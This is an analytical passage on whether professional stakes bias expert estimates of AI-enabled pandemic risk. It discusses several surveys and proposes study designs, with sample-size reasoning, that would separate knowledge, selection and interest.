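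All participants, regardless of expertise, also chose their top three concerns from the 24 risks. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8 percent of participants picked. Random choices would have produced 12.5 percent, so the worry is probably not confined to people who work on weapons. Specialists were not always the most alarmed. Excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth among all participants' concerns but twentieth in the severity ratings, which came from people with expertise in that risk.

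These two rankings come from different questions, so they can't show how much people favor their own field. But Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could check whether experts on weapons chose that category as a top concern more often than the other experts did. Such a difference would show that people worry more about their own subject, but not why.

### Signs of a stake

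A survey about Covid-19 comes closer to testing the effect of a particular stake, because virologists have an interest in whether people blame laboratories for pandemics. *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 168 scientists. On average, they put the chance of a natural origin at 77 percent and of a laboratory accident at 21 percent, according to *Virologists and epidemiologists back natural origin for COVID-19, survey suggests* (Enserink, 2024).

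Virologists put the chance that a laboratory accident would cause a future pandemic at 8 percent, compared with 21 percent for other scientists. Their professional stake would favor a lower estimate. Yet answers about Covid-19 itself varied little with the scientists' background, although virologists had even more to lose on that question. Virologists may also give lower estimates because they know more about how laboratories contain viruses, or because people who think such laboratories are dangerous avoid working in them.

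The sample was not very reliable, either. Wain-Hobson points out in *Specialist Opinion* that only 15 percent of the 1,138 scientists approached gave usable answers. Enserink reports that a third of the respondents claimed to be familiar with a paper that didn't exist. Those respondents may also have overstated how much their estimates rested on evidence.

The 46 experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey probably had different stakes. Twenty-seven reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity alone and eight in laboratory biology alone. Those with only biosecurity expertise would be more likely to gain from alarm, while those with only laboratory expertise would be more likely to suffer from new limits on research. The institute's summary gives medians for the experts as a whole and doesn't divide them by specialty, employer or source of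 funding. Even if it did, these two groups would be too small to reveal anything but a very large difference.

The institute asked the experts to suppose that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus. Their median estimate of the epidemic risk rose to 1.25 percent, then fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA sellers to screen orders and customers. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove almost 90 percent of the added risk. Biosecurity specialists who have campaigned for screening have a professional interest in concluding that it works, but superforecasters also expected the safeguards to reduce the risk substantially.

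If specialists publicly exaggerate or play down the danger, they might be more candid anonymously. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization that encourages people to work on preventing pandemics, collected the views of 12 experienced specialists from governments, foundations, universities and companies in *Anonymous answers*. The interviews date from when ChatGPT was still new, so they are of little use for judging today's models, but they can show how much specialists disagreed when speaking anonymously.

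The specialists disagreed widely. One called the idea that language models would spread dangerous biotechnology "hyperbolic sci-fi stories." Another had heard for 20 years that each new technology would let anyone become a bioterrorist, and found the current discussion "a little too alarmist." A third thought that designing new pathogens, once expected to be decades away, might become feasible within months or years.

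The skeptics were disagreeing with an organization known to worry about pandemics, and some of them earn their living from biosecurity. Their answers are good evidence that a career in the field doesn't make everyone alarmed. They aren't evidence of a secret consensus, since Filippa Lentzos and others have expressed similar doubts under their own names. Because the answers are anonymous, readers also can't compare them with the same people's public statements, which would be the best way to detect whether respondents withhold their views in public.

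Some respondents raised concerns that specialists might be less willing to discuss publicly. One said that several colleagues had left biosecurity for AI work and feared that losing so many capable people would be a mistake. Another said that few people had spent more than a few hundred hours thinking about AI and biology. If so, many of the people surveyed as experts had expertise in only one of the two subjects and were guessing about the other.

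Professional interests were again easier to see in the recommendations. The specialist who dismissed language models wanted the US government to pay for AI tools that could judge whether a DNA order was dangerous, because design tools would eventually defeat existing checks. Another said AI had not changed their priorities much and the field should continue its current work "with renewed urgency." Both recommendations may be right, but they show that specialists who completely disagree about chatbots can still find reasons to support their field.

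### Comparisons that would isolate a stake

Researchers could learn more from comparisons for which knowledge, selection and stakes predict different results.

| Comparison | If specialists know more | If worried people enter the field | If the stake matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists rate dangers outside their field | Their estimates are higher only in their own field | Their estimates are higher for many dangers | Their estimates are higher where they have something to gain |
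| Specialists and superforecasters see the same new evidence | The gap narrows | The gap may remain | Specialists respond less to evidence that hurts their interests |
| Researchers with similar training face different losses from new rules | Their estimates are similar | They differed before they chose their work | They diverge after the rules threaten some of them |
| Specialists answer anonymously or under their own names, at random | No difference | No difference | Named answers suit employers and funders better |

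The study of Active Site's trial has most of the data needed to compare how groups respond to new evidence. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 participants learned the trial's results and estimated the outbreak risk again. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Biosecurity experts have more to lose from reassuring news than superforecasters do. If the experts lowered their estimates by less, that would be a sign that their stake influenced them, although they might also have had better reasons to distrust the trial.

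Parry and colleagues report the changes for the whole panel and for the 15 people who had best predicted the trial, but not for each profession. The 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. Their median estimate fell from 0.18 to 0.10 percent. They were somewhat less worried than the others both before and after, but opinions varied so widely that the difference means little.

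Participants also said how the result of a future trial would change their estimates. If 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, the median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7 percent. They didn't expect this soon, predicting a 7 percent success rate with AI in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. If a new trial does find a large effect, researchers can check who raises their estimate as promised and who finds a new objection. The check would work for people with a stake in reassurance as well as those with a stake in alarm, because both gave their answers before seeing the result.

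Any such study would need far more people. The middle half of the panel's first estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. If estimates with that much spread follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, researchers would need about 200 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a threefold difference. Detecting even a tenfold difference would require about 46 per group, more than the number of either virologists or biosecurity experts in the 2026 study. Comparing how much each person's estimate changes would probably require fewer people, because it removes differences in their starting estimates.

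Randomly assigning respondents to answer by name or anonymously would be the easiest of these comparisons to carry out. It would rule out knowledge and selection as explanations for any difference in answers, since both groups would contain the same kinds of people. But it would measure only the pressure to please an audience, not a bias that specialists sincerely hold.
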